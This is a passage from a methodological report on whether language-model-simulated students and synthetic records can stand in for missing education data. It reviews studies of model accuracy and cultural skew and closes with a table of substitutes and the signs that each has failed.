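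Tests elsewhere had similar results. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models 489 questions from an American national assessment. No combination of model and instructions matched the average student across both subjects and all three grades. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found none of 18 models reliable enough to replace human test-takers in a pilot test. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, used real mathematics tutoring conversations and found that models given only instructions simulated students poorly. Further training on real conversations helped a lot, but the results were still limited.

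In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) asked ten language models to rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national high school exam, without asking them to play students. All ten rated the questions too easy, typically by 1 to 3 points on a ten-point scale. Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced smaller errors than any model did, but could not have ranked the questions. When the instructions to four of the models named one of seven countries, the ratings moved by only about a third of a point, and the changes did not consistently follow the countries' real results. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may rank questions better.

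Some evidence supports simulation. *Generative Students*, a system that gives each simulated student a list of what they know, produced answers that had a correlation of 0.72 with those of real students, according to the review *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025). *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) concludes that simulated classes can be a cheap way to screen mathematics questions, and that models that are weaker at mathematics often imitate struggling students better.

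Arithmetic shows how much real data such a simulation can save. Suppose a ministry wants to know the average difficulty of several thousand questions, tries 100 of them on real pupils, and simulates answers to all of them. It can use the 100 to correct the simulation, and the result is about as precise as a trial of this many questions:

number tried on real pupils / (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between simulated and real difficulty. With r = 0.30, the 100 questions are worth 110, so the simulation saves almost nothing. With r = 0.46 they are worth 127, and with r = 0.72 about 208. The ministry can't know r without testing real pupils, and the r it finds in one country may not hold in another.

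### Why simulated students share the data's skew

A language model can simulate pupils in rural Peru only from what people have written, and most people who write online live elsewhere. *Synthetic social data* (2025) says that the training text may over-represent groups such as English-speaking, Western and urban people. It argues that even small, unrepresentative samples of people often give a more accurate picture than model-generated data.

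In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models that answered values surveys as a "typical person" landed in the Catholic European region of a well-known map of national values. Naming a country moved the answers in the right direction, but not far enough. The answers also varied much less than real people's, so the simulated population lacked the unusual people whom datasets often miss. Asking in the local language may not solve these problems. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents in Lithuanian, warns that translation raises the problem of measurement invariance twice, because the model learned mainly from English and then answers a Lithuanian questionnaire.

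Simulating more students only repeats the model's assumptions, so the average becomes more precise but no more accurate.

The same applies to synthetic records that software makes by altering or blending real ones. A file with 10 rural learners and 490 synthetic ones contains no more information about rural life than the original 10 did, though standard software will calculate margins of error as if all 500 were real.

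A close match between simulated and real students on one survey topic can mislead, because the match may be poor on others. For *HACHIMI*, the largest collection of simulated students, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a Chinese language model to write descriptions of a million students. They had another model answer survey questions in the role of some of these students, and compared the answers with those of real students in PISA 2022. In each of five world regions, they compared the average answers of 16 groups, defined by achievement, gender and psychological risk. For confidence in mathematics, the correlation between the simulated and real group averages was above 0.95 in every region, but it was around zero for mental health and negative for workload.

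The high correlation is less impressive than it looks because each description included the student's level of achievement, and it is easy to predict that high achievers feel more confident. The correlation also compares groups within a region, so it can't show whether the model can reproduce differences between students in Latin America and East Asia. The template for the descriptions does not list a country, and the questions were in Chinese for every region. Jiang and colleagues themselves warn against using the simulated students in place of real evidence on matters such as well-being.

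Training a model on real answers can reduce the skew. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes a model whose answers came closer to real ones after it was trained on country-level results of global surveys, even for countries outside its training data. But this training requires surveys of real people in many countries, which are hardest to find for the places that most need a substitute.

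### Which substitute to try

The choice depends on what is missing:

| Gap | What to try first | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Every group is in the data, but in the wrong proportions | Weighting | The effective sample size is too small, or the weighted data miss a known national figure |
| A model makes more errors of one kind for some group | Moving the cut-off, then resampling by group or behaviour | The other kind of error grows, and the group's AUC stays the same |
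| There are a few hundred local outcomes, and a model from a similar system | Adjusting the borrowed model | The slope is near zero, or a simple local model does as well |
| Useful records exist but can't leave their institutions | Federated or secure analysis | The shared model does worse than a local one for some institution or group |
| No pupil has yet tried a new question or tutor | Simulated students, to find obvious faults | The simulation can't tell which questions real pupils find hard |
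| A group is absent, or the same behaviour may mean something different there | New local data with outcomes | |

There is no substitute in the case shown in the last row. The same is true when a wrong prediction could mean a student loses a place on a course, because the institution then needs to know the model's error rate among its own students.

Every substitute in the table except weighting needs some real local results to check whether it works. A team with little money should therefore first collect a modest local test group, including about 100 learners with the rarer outcome, and keep it out of all training and adjustment. It can then try several substitutes cheaply and see whether any is good enough.
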